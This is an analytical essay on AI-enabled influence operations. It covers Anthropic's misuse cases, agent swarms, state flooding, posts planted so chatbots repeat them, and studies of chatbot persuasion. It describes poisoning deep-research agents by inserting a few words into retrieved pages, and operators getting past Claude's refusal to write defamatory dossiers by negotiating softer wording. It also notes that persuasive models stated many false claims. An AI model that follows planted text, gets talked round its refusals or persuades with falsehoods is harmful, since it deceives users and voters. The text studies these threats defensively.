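Companies and researchers who look for such campaigns online now mostly call them influence operations. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines these as efforts to manipulate the information environment in order to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what people perceive, believe or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination".

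Covert political content almost always fits this definition. A campaign of posts under invented names meets every requirement because it is organised, aims to change opinions and hides its sponsor. A councillor who once praises himself under a false name might be an exception. So covert political text from a language model is a new way of doing something familiar, and critics who say it differs from spam are drawing a distinction that scholars of propaganda drew before spam existed.

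Anthropic's definition also covers more than covert persuasion, because the word "typically" allows for operations whose source is open. One of the nine cases in its report concerns people who used Claude to write for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova produced articles that appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti, both known to belong to the Russian state. The deception was in publishing the same story at one outlet after another, so that readers would think several newsrooms had confirmed it.

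The definition of influence operations covers "public discourse" as well as politics, so a thousand posts like Dana's across every health forum in the country would probably qualify.

When political deception works, it can harm people who weren't deceived. The woman who buys useless capsules loses her own $30, but a voter who believes a planted story helps to choose a government for millions of people who never saw it and can't protect themselves by reading carefully. This is a reason to think that the political cases do more harm than the commercial ones, even when the trick is identical.

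### An advertising agency with 70 newsrooms

In one of Anthropic's cases, a single Claude account supplied content to about 70 news websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran on the same hosting setup, which let investigators connect them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for audiences on six continents.

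The agency required the same structured output in every prompt, with exact character limits and three or four links to other articles on the site, so that software could publish the result automatically. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and based others on real journalists' stories, which it rewrote with a slant to suit the audience. The same story sometimes appeared with opposite slants in different places. Claude also added a political angle to some stories that had none. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments, many with AI-generated profile photos.

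On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, each with its tone adjusted for a different region. Like the spammer on Eden's blog, the operators varied the wording but did not stagger the posting times.

Anthropic writes that the network changed its politics according to who was paying. That is plausible, since the sites argued both sides, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who had commissioned anything. Its best clue is the network's connection to Congo. The network ran 318 articles on the country, which generally supported the Congolese government over mineral deals and Rwanda, and in the first weeks most of the personas that followed its X accounts had ties to Congo. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work, and the 318 articles are less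 than 4 percent of the total. The rest may have been work for other customers, cover for the articles that mattered, or an attempt to raise the sites' search rankings, which the articles were built to do.

### A thousand accounts for Malaysia

Another operation belonged to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company sold access to a platform that it presented as a defence against disinformation, but described in its own documentation as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform mainly targeted Malaysia.

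The operators used Claude to build most of it. One part combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with attention to race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. Another part ran about a thousand fake X accounts. The software "warmed up" each account by making it look like a real person's for a while before using it, and regularly renewed its cookies and IP address to avoid detection.

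A dashboard let the user choose how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the account of the sitting prime minister. That doesn't show that he or his office asked for them. Fake views are an odd case for any theory of persuasion because they contain no message, take up nobody's time, and mislead people only about how many others have looked.

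The platform's news site, Malaysia Pulse, dates from May 2026. Claude rewrote real Malaysian reporting several times over for the site, which ran the results under invented bylines. The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, as independent Malaysian journalism. Removing the attribution turned white propaganda into black propaganda without changing the argument.

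The operators also produced dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude refused some of this work and at one point identified a dossier as material for political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued.

Anthropic found that the operator had sought a contract, apparently without success, with Malaysia's national communications regulator, the MCMC, which is now investigating the operation. The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) reported on 18 November that the MCMC had asked Anthropic for more information. Five days later, a deputy minister told parliament that there was still no progress because Anthropic had not replied (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). Malaysians therefore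 know the contractor's name but not who hired it, if anyone did.

### Commerce and politics from one template

A single operator in Kenya, who also worked under the name "Elkins Marketer", had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart. The instructions asked for posts that looked like spontaneous grassroots comment, which makes this a clear case of astroturfing. The operator reused the template word for word to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

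Commercial and political campaigns can now share all their machinery, and a reader can't tell them apart by style. Their agendas still differ because each campaign involves both a contractor and a sponsor, who have separate interests. The contractor wants a fee, whether the campaign is political or sells magnesium. The sponsor of a political campaign wants a vote or a friendlier view of a mineral deal. Readers have more reason to care about the sponsor, whose interest decided what the posts would claim. Anyone who looks only at the contractor will wrongly conclude that all influence has become commercial.

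Investigators can often describe the contractor who did the work but can't establish who ordered it, as Anthropic found in the French, Turkish and Kenyan cases. Anthropic lists plausible deniability as one reason to hire a firm. The discovery test is harder to apply when the client is unknown. A reader who learns that a French advertising agency wrote her local news has good reason to distrust it, but she can't correct for the slant without knowing who the client was.

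There may also be no political sponsor. In 2016, people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran more than a hundred websites about American politics because visitors brought in advertising money. Many of the sites published false stories in favour of Donald Trump. If LKM slanted its stories mainly to attract visitors, its sites have more in common with those in Veles than with Radio Free Europe, but nobody could tell this from the articles alone.

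### How far the campaigns spread

Anthropic rates its cases on the Breakout Scale, which the influence operations investigator Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories, and an operation moves up as its content spreads beyond the accounts and communities where it started. All the examples are Anthropic's except "Dark Clark", which is OpenAI's.

| Category | How far the content travels | Example |
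|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond its first community | The French agency's sites and the Turkish firm's platform |
| Three | It spreads among several communities on several platforms | Invented Bengali news, made into videos that appeared on a number of Bangladesh-focused channels |
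| Four | It moves from social media into the mainstream media | Pro-Russian stories on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
| Six | It brings about a policy response or some other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of Anthropic's cases |

The French and Turkish operations were both rated Category Two because their content appeared on more than one platform but Anthropic found no sign that real communities had picked it up. The Turkish firm's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one official, but those figures came from the operators' own tools. Anthropic can see a campaign being prepared on Claude but has to rely on public evidence for what happens afterwards.

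The scale ignores volume, which is one of its merits. Nearly 9,000 articles earned a Category Two, while an operation whose widest success began with a claimed fake email to schools in Lima earned a Category Five. The scale is worse at separating what a campaign achieved from what its sponsor already owned. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded the Central African station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. A sponsor with its own station can reach Category Four without fooling an editor. The scale also measures only how far content travels, and people can see a lot of propaganda without believing it.

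### What autonomous agents change

In the French network, software followed a fixed routine that people had designed. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to choose its own next steps towards a goal, can also decide when to post and how to reply to people. That would make an account harder to expose by talking to it. If a suspicious reader asked Dana which brand of melatonin had left her groggy, the agent running the account would name one and give the same answer a month later.

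Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory,
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content,
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies,
4. operates with minimal human oversight, and
5. can work across several platforms.

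They expect such a swarm to be especially good at creating synthetic consensus. People often adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to the evidence. A swarm could introduce the same view into communities that normally disagree, with each persona using the local slang, so that people on both sides would seem to have reached it separately. Real members would then repeat it, making the agreement look even broader. Crowds can judge better than experts, but only when their members judge independently, as the five honest users of the capsule did.

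Some of this has happened. Crude botnets have long copied messages to simulate agreement, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The rest is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as conditional. They project that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations to find what works, and keep agents inside a community long enough to change how its members talk. They also note that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive and that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. That may be right, but cheaper and faster posting would not necessarily have reached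 people who were easier to persuade.

Internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy suggest that it wanted to build a system of this kind. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described the documents in August 2025. The documents describe a system for collecting social media data, profiling individuals and generating posts tailored to them through realistic persona accounts. They also mention work on Hong Kong and Taiwan and files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or doing this sort of profiling. The documents are good evidence of what the company meant to offer, but weaker evidence of what it delivered.

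In September 2026, The New York Times reported that AI agents had been used to create thousands of fake accounts, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). US intelligence and outside experts traced the accounts to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The operators had modified freely downloadable Chinese models. Their agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false material about politics and current events. American officials called this one of the first times that agents built on such models had handled every stage of a campaign.

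One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, ran roughly 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. The company says it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments did not raise engagement much. If the company is telling the truth, no sponsor wanted to change anybody's vote, so this was not covert persuasion. Israelis who read the comments were still wrong about who was arguing with them. The roughly 9,000 accounts that did not work also support the view that trusted accounts, rather than text, are now the scarce part of a campaign.

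Perhaps the most disturbing use of an agent in Anthropic's report involved only one identity. A network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, cloned the Telegram account of a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not realize they were talking to an impostor. The agent took over friendships the activist had already made, so it did not have to become a trusted friend from scratch, which Scott Alexander doubted bots would often manage.

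Even so, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Its four-level ladder helps place the cases. On the first level, people use models to write, and on the second, they direct a collection of personas. On the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to what happens, with less supervision. On the fourth, which remains speculative, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The French and Turkish operations belong on the second level. The accounts the Times described may reach the third, depending on how much the agents learned from replies.

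### Flooding

All these operators apparently wanted to make people believe something, or were preparing to. Some governments instead fill online conversations with posts that serve their purpose even if nobody believes them.

In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested whether China's "50-cent party", commenters who supposedly earned 50 cents a post, existed to argue with the government's critics, as observers had assumed. They used leaked emails from the internet propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in southern China. The emails contained nearly 44,000 fabricated posts from 2013 and 2014, almost all written by government employees.

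About 80 percent of the posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs and hopeful remarks about China's future. Almost none argued with anyone. The posts came in bursts, some after unrest such as the 2013 riots in Xinjiang. King and colleagues concluded that the government was trying to change the subject, since arguing would have kept people talking about what had angered them.

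They estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year across the country. Roughly half appeared on government websites, and about one in 178 posts on commercial sites was fake. They extrapolated the national figure from a single district, so it is much less certain than their finding about what the posts contained. At that rate, fake posts spread evenly through the year would drown out very little, so the strategy makes sense only because they appeared in bursts, when people had something else to discuss.

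*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes a similar approach in Ethiopia, where the government has added a "media army", paid influencers and coordinated messages to its older methods of censorship and internet shutdowns. This is partly meant to overwhelm competing accounts and keep debate on the state's chosen subjects. Models could make this much cheaper, since cheerleading is easy to write and doesn't need to hold up in a conversation.

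The Chinese posts are difficult to classify as either spam or covert persuasion. Like spam, they are numerous and use up the attention of people who came to talk about something else. But a pharmacy spammer distracts most people only as a side effect of reaching his few buyers, whereas the Chinese government wanted to distract them. Its posts also hid their sponsor and passed for spontaneous patriotism, so they were covert persuasion as well, provided that getting people to stop discussing a riot, without needing to win an argument, counts as changing what they do.

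"Slopaganda", Klincewicz and colleagues' word for unwanted AI content with a political purpose, crosses the same boundary in the other direction, because it doesn't require a hidden source. In February 2025, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video of Gaza rebuilt as a luxury resort with a golden statue of himself. He posted it from his own account, which made it white propaganda, the kind that doesn't hide its source, and few viewers can have mistaken it for news footage. If repetition alone can persuade people, slop like this can persuade them without being disguised.

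Some mass-produced content with a hidden political purpose has almost no human readers. According to Le Courrier de France's *Ce réseau russe publie des milliers d'articles que presque personne ne lit* (2026), a French state agency has mapped 193 pro-Russian sites, one of which published 1,687 articles in German on a single day in June 2023, and almost nobody read them. Orr Bueno's *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Pages like these have too few readers to waste much of people's time or persuade many of them, at least until another system passes their claims on.

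These cases are a problem for the argument that hidden persuasion is worse than spam. That argument depends on wasted attention being a minor, private harm and on covert persuasion looking like something people want to read. In Zhanggong, officials used dull posts to draw attention away from public grievances, and those harmed included anyone who wanted to hold the government accountable.

Flooding therefore doesn't fit cleanly into either spam or covert influence. Much of its political damage comes from the attention it takes up, so anyone ranking the two harms can't attribute all of that damage to covert persuasion.

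## Posts planted for chatbots to repeat

Suppose the woman who can't sleep skips the forum and asks a chatbot which supplement to try. The chatbot may search the web, find Dana's post and write that people with insomnia often recommend the capsule. She then gets the company's recommendation with no mention of the invented nurse. If the company wrote the post for this purpose, it is planted content, meaning posts or pages that someone publishes so that search engines and chatbots will repeat them as independent information. Unlike an advertiser in ChatGPT, the company pays the chatbot's operator nothing, and the operator doesn't know the company is involved.

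### How a post becomes an answer

A post can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. The developer may have included it in the text from which the model learned, so that it very slightly changes what the model tends to write and leaves no record of where it came from. Or the chatbot may find it on the web after the user asks her question. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe how the search works:

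1. Software rewrites the user's question as search queries.
2. A search engine returns candidate pages.
3. A ranking program scores the pages for relevance and credibility.
4. The language model writes an answer from the passages that survive, with links to some of the pages.

Software chose which sources to trust before the woman read anything, whereas an ordinary results page would have given her a list of links to judge for herself. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, and found that each took between 20.5 and 70.8 percent of its citations from just 20 sites. Many of these sites publish whatever their users write. The researchers tried to open accounts on 22 publishing platforms connected with often-cited sites, and 15 had only low or medium barriers to registering and posting.

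*Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an audit which found that Reddit's AI search chose formal, heavily upvoted comments more often and comments about personal experience less often. If other chatbots choose comments the same way, they may be less likely to repeat a story like Dana's, which appeals to people because it is personal.

The model then rewrites the passage in its own even tone, which removes the slang, the username and most signs of salesmanship. A link may remain, but few people follow it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) draws on a month of browsing by 900 Americans. They clicked on a source cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many results pages, in only about 1 percent of visits.

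A chatbot can leave out who is behind a post even when the post says so openly. If the company's sales manager recommends the capsule under her own name and job title, a chatbot may repeat the recommendation without the job title. The company has hidden nothing, so this isn't covert persuasion, but the woman who reads the answer knows no more about the seller than if Dana had written the post.

### A made-up research topic for $14

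Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary posting is enough to get into chatbots' answers. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on three topics across nine platforms, with invented phrases and figures that they could recognise later. One topic was a concept that did not exist, and eight of the ten services cited the articles about it within a week. From a service's first citation onwards, 62.9 percent of answers about the concept cited the articles and 32.2 percent contained the invented details.

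On a matter of opinion that was already widely discussed, those rates were only 18.8 and 3.5 percent, and seven of the services never cited the articles. For an invented product, they were 36.4 and 4.7 percent. A chatbot that cites a planted page therefore often leaves out the claim it was planted to spread.

Where the researchers posted seemed to matter more than how much they posted. In all five matched pairs, the article on a site that the services already cited often showed up before the matching article on a site they rarely cited. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to get a citation, and one got none from 40. A pharmacy spammer, by contrast, relies on volume and posts a link in several thousand threads.

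The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to promote another fictitious research topic. Within 28 minutes, the company had published 13 posts from accounts with a history of unrelated commercial posts. An hour later, Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited one of them and repeated the made-up details. A single purchase on a subject with no competition doesn't show how often such services succeed, but the price suggests that a small seller could afford to try one.

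Deleting planted posts doesn't immediately stop chatbots from citing them. When the researchers took down their 27 articles, citations fell, but some services still cited the deleted pages four days later.

### The biohackers forum

Reddit attracts this kind of marketing because its users seem to be talking to one another rather than selling. Google and OpenAI pay for access to its content, and chatbots cite it heavily. In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements, experimental drugs and longevity, stopped accepting separate posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and those discussed there range from approved medicines to injectable compounds tested only in animals. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that, according to the moderators, companies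 selling these products were covertly using the forum to influence chatbots.

PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) quotes a moderator who was fairly relaxed about brands that join a thread and recommend themselves, since "that type of marketing has always existed", but much more worried about threads that an agency had started. The agency asks a vague question, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation, and members reply in good faith because they all have an opinion. The busy thread is then more likely to reach chatbots, and the agency's accounts slip brand names in among the honest replies. Like the researchers whom "Mia Clark" hired in Latin America, the members do real work that makes a hidden sponsor more credible.

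The moderators moved these subjects into weekly threads, where they can watch them more easily. Some members are teenagers hoping to grow a few inches taller, and the moderators feared that sellers would persuade them to inject something. The new rule also means that a person with a real question about a peptide can no longer start a discussion of it. The moderators knew this, and TechSpot quotes one on the risk of becoming "punitive to the people who aren't doing this maliciously". The rule leaves the old threads in place, where chatbots can find them.

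The case shows what sellers are attempting more clearly than what they have achieved. Moderators recognised the campaigns mainly by their pattern, and nobody has counted the chatbot answers that changed as a result. But agencies do advertise the service, and PPC Land quotes one that offers "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts". According to TNW's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*, another marketer, Shanzila Ahmed, said posts for clients had reached ChatGPT within a day, though Reddit later removed some of them.

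According to Reddit figures reported by TNW, the site's upgraded detection software was finding about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026, and users saw 20 percent less spam than a year before. Reddit did not say how many of the 25,000 were meant for chatbots, so the figure is not a count of planted content. It also leaves out spam the software missed and much of what people removed by hand. TechCentral.ie's *Reddit deploys AI in fight against manipulation by bots* (2026) notes that volunteer moderators made more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025.

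### Thirteen words on one page

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how little text a seller would need to plant. Deep-research agents are programs that run many searches on a question and write a report with sources. The researchers gave three freely available agents 176 questions on subjects such as restaurants, dating apps and antivirus software. The questions fell into 11 groups, each asking for much the same thing in different words. The agents wrote their own searches but kept retrieving the same few Reddit threads and YouTube pages.

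The researchers used software to intercept search results on their way to the agent, instead of posting anything on the web. Whenever a chosen page came up, the software added about 13 words praising something that did not exist. One agent then told its user that Sol Azteca, an imaginary restaurant in Austin, was "highly recommended".

With one altered page for each group, the added words reached the agent in 57 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the agent. In those runs, 38 to 51 percent of the reports named the invented product or business. Over all runs, the figure was 22 to 37 percent. This is the better measure of how often the trick works, because a seller can't make an agent find the page. The agents recommended a fake roadside-assistance service more readily than a fake cryptocurrency.

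In the main test, the altered pages hardly ever came up for the two groups of supplement questions. For weight loss, the researchers suspect that official health sites crowded them out. They later tried 460 questions, adapted from supplement forums, about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence. For these questions, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 of its reports, or 10 percent.

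These figures may not carry over to the products most people use. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the test assumed that the forum's moderators would leave a planted comment up long enough for a search engine to index it. Commercial agents also differ in how much they rely on user-written pages. Only 0.4 percent of the sources that OpenAI's Deep Research cited (three of 748) were user-written pages on the main platforms, compared with 12.1 percent for Google's equivalent.

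A spam filter that removes clumsy text would make the problem worse. The planted sentences were smoother than what real people write on Reddit, so the filter would tend to keep the advertising and remove what people wrote themselves.

### The Pravda network

The operators of the Pravda network seem not to mind whether anyone reads their sites, whereas the peptide sellers presumably want people to read their threads. The French state agency VIGINUM exposed the network, a group of little-read pro-Russian sites, in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on a language model whose developers kept the network out of its training data, says the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pulse Z cites a later count of up to 23,000 articles in a day.

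Researchers call the apparent aim "LLM grooming", filling the web with claims so that language models will learn or retrieve them. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on Russian disinformation, describes the articles as low-quality material made for software to collect. This aim is partly a guess, based on how few people read the articles. A contractor paid for output or trying to impress Moscow might also publish millions of articles that nobody opens.

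In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and included in its count some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. They put 13 prompts, some their own and some NewsGuard's, to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

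Several groups have since tested newer models. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Дослідження* (2026) says the British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a front that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focuses on claims that mainstream news outlets hardly cover.

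| Audit | Systems tested | What they did with the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | Repeated them in 33% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four chatbots | Supported them in 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five models | Supported them in about 17%, used them without naming the origin in 31% and rebutted them in 52% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Six chatbots | Debunked them in about 75% |
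| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Stated them as fact in about 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) |

The percentages don't form a trend, because each group chose different claims and counted different things. GDI's headline figure, that both models repeated about 70 percent of the claims, includes answers that went on to doubt them. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the percentages, and none of the audits sampled what real users ask.

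NPR also ran its 30 questions through ordinary search engines. The chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged less often than a page of search results did, but the AI summaries above the results did so more often than the results themselves. People who move from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less state propaganda, which is some evidence against the view that chatbots have made hidden influence worse in every case.

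### Manipulation or missing information?

Alyukov and colleagues think that the network's occasional successes have little to do with grooming. They attribute them to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever else exists. Pravda links appeared when a prompt closely matched a story that hardly anyone but Pravda had covered, such as a detailed claim about biological laboratories in Armenia. If millions of articles had shifted the models generally, the links should have appeared in answers to all sorts of questions.

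This is good evidence that the flood has not changed what models say about well-covered subjects. It is much weaker evidence against manipulation, because planted pages would also produce a cluster of citations in obscure places. All of the articles in Liu and colleagues' study were planted, and they also did best where nothing else existed, though the researchers caution that their topics differed in other ways too.

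Sponsors can also create a void. GDI asked chatbots whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian town. It had not, so mainstream outlets had no event to report, and a search could find little besides the Russian state's account. Mistral replied in one trial that Russia had taken the town "as of August 2026". Anyone who invents an event, or a peptide, is at first the leading source on it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) both treat voids as something hostile states exploit. The two explanations are compatible, because posts are easier to plant where information is scarce.

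Planted posts can reach only a limited number of people when they depend on subjects that few other sources cover. Few users will ask about Volnoye, and those who ask about the war in general will get answers from better sources. The peptide sellers can expect a larger audience, because many people want to know whether a new compound works and no good trial has tested it. On this evidence, planted content looks more dangerous to shoppers than to voters, at least in countries with an active press.

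### Two harms from one thread

The companies involved call this spam. Google extended its spam policies in May 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, though Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites the Cornell Tech work as a reason to expect enforcement to be difficult. Manic (2026), in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, argues that the method is old. Link farms were groups of websites that existed to raise a page's Google ranking by linking to it, and Google eventually learned to penalise them. On this view, Google and Reddit will deal with planted posts in the same way, and the harm is not a new kind.

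Manic is right about the technique, since link farms and planted posts both fool a ranking program. But someone who reached a page through a link farm could still see that it was a shop. When a chatbot summarizes planted posts, the reader sees advice and is misled about its source as well as its popularity.

The word "spam" also doesn't fit all of these cases. Spam takes up other people's attention, but the Pravda articles, though published in bulk, take up almost nobody's. The Cornell test involved one sentence on one page, which isn't bulk. Both would still mislead a chatbot's user about whose interests the answer served.

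The biohackers threads are both spam and covert persuasion, but the two harms are distinct and affect different people. Forum members spend their evenings answering a question that an agency asked for its own purposes. Chatbot users who have never visited the forum get a seller's recommendation presented as common experience. If chatbots stopped using Reddit, those users would be safe, but the members would still have wasted their time. If the agency replaced its hundred threads with one well-placed comment, the forum would lose almost nothing, but the users might be misled just as often.

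Spam and hidden persuasion aren't fully independent harms, though. When Liu and colleagues published 20 articles about a made-up topic on one site, they got 128 citations, compared with 24 for a topic with a single article. The Pravda network can't predict which obscure question somebody will ask, so it has a reason to publish on everything. Sponsors like these persuade partly through volume, so a rule that limited bulk posting would also limit some hidden influence.

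Planted content doesn't have to be readable. Most people would close a Pravda article after a paragraph, but a chatbot can repeat its claims in good prose, so a sponsor can still reach them with badly written text. Skipping rubbish protects readers from the pharmacy link, but it doesn't help when they never see the original article.

Counting removals is a reasonable way to measure how much rubbish a forum's members have avoided. It is a much weaker measure of how well people who ask chatbots for advice are protected, because even if Reddit catches 25,000 posts a day, a single comment it misses can influence the answers to many different questions.

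## Whether covert machine persuasion changes minds

The case against covert persuasion depends partly on whether it works. There is strong evidence that language models can change people's opinions, but the evidence that hiding the source makes them more persuasive is mixed, and there is little evidence that real covert campaigns have reached many people.

### Conversations with a persuasive chatbot

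Two large studies of political conversations with chatbots came out in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

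Lin and colleagues ran the *Nature* study before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot talked with 2,306 Americans and argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers later ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews both studies.

In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

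| Study | What participants knew about their partner | Average shift on a 0–100 scale | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | The models had instructions not to reveal that they meant to persuade | 8.6 to 11.8 points for the leading models | 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | They knew that an AI would try to persuade them | 2 to 3 points towards a presidential candidate | About a third after a month |
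| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | The researchers didn't tell them whether it was a person or an AI | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points for AI after 5 to 10 months, nothing detectable for humans |

A ten-point shift means that someone who rated a policy at 45 now rates it at 55, not that one person in ten has changed sides. In the 2026 study, though, 48 percent of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

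The effect on presidential candidates was much smaller, presumably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. When Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. Someone choosing a magnesium capsule probably starts with even weaker opinions.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is suggestive, but these results are shifts on an opinion scale, not changes in vote choice. The advertising estimate also comes from campaigns in which the other side was advertising too, whereas participants talked to a chatbot without hearing from an opposing side.

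The conversations in the *Science* study lasted nine minutes on average, while Dana's post takes a minute to read. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some participants a single 200-word message. GPT-4o's message shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 2.9 points more. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three earlier experiments with 4,829 people, in which messages written by models worked about as well as messages written by ordinary people. A company therefore gains little persuasive power by having a model write a forum post, but it pays much less to produce posts by the thousand.

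### Why the models were persuasive

The models in the *Science* study persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values and sympathetic listening. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which should ease some of the fears about chatbots targeting individual voters.

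Many of the facts were wrong. When the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but they didn't reduce it either. In the 2026 study, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied to them.

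The 2026 study also suggests a limit on what a disguised model can do in live conversation. The AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. After about eight hours of training against the AI, the debaters performed as well as a version of it that had to write short messages at human speed.

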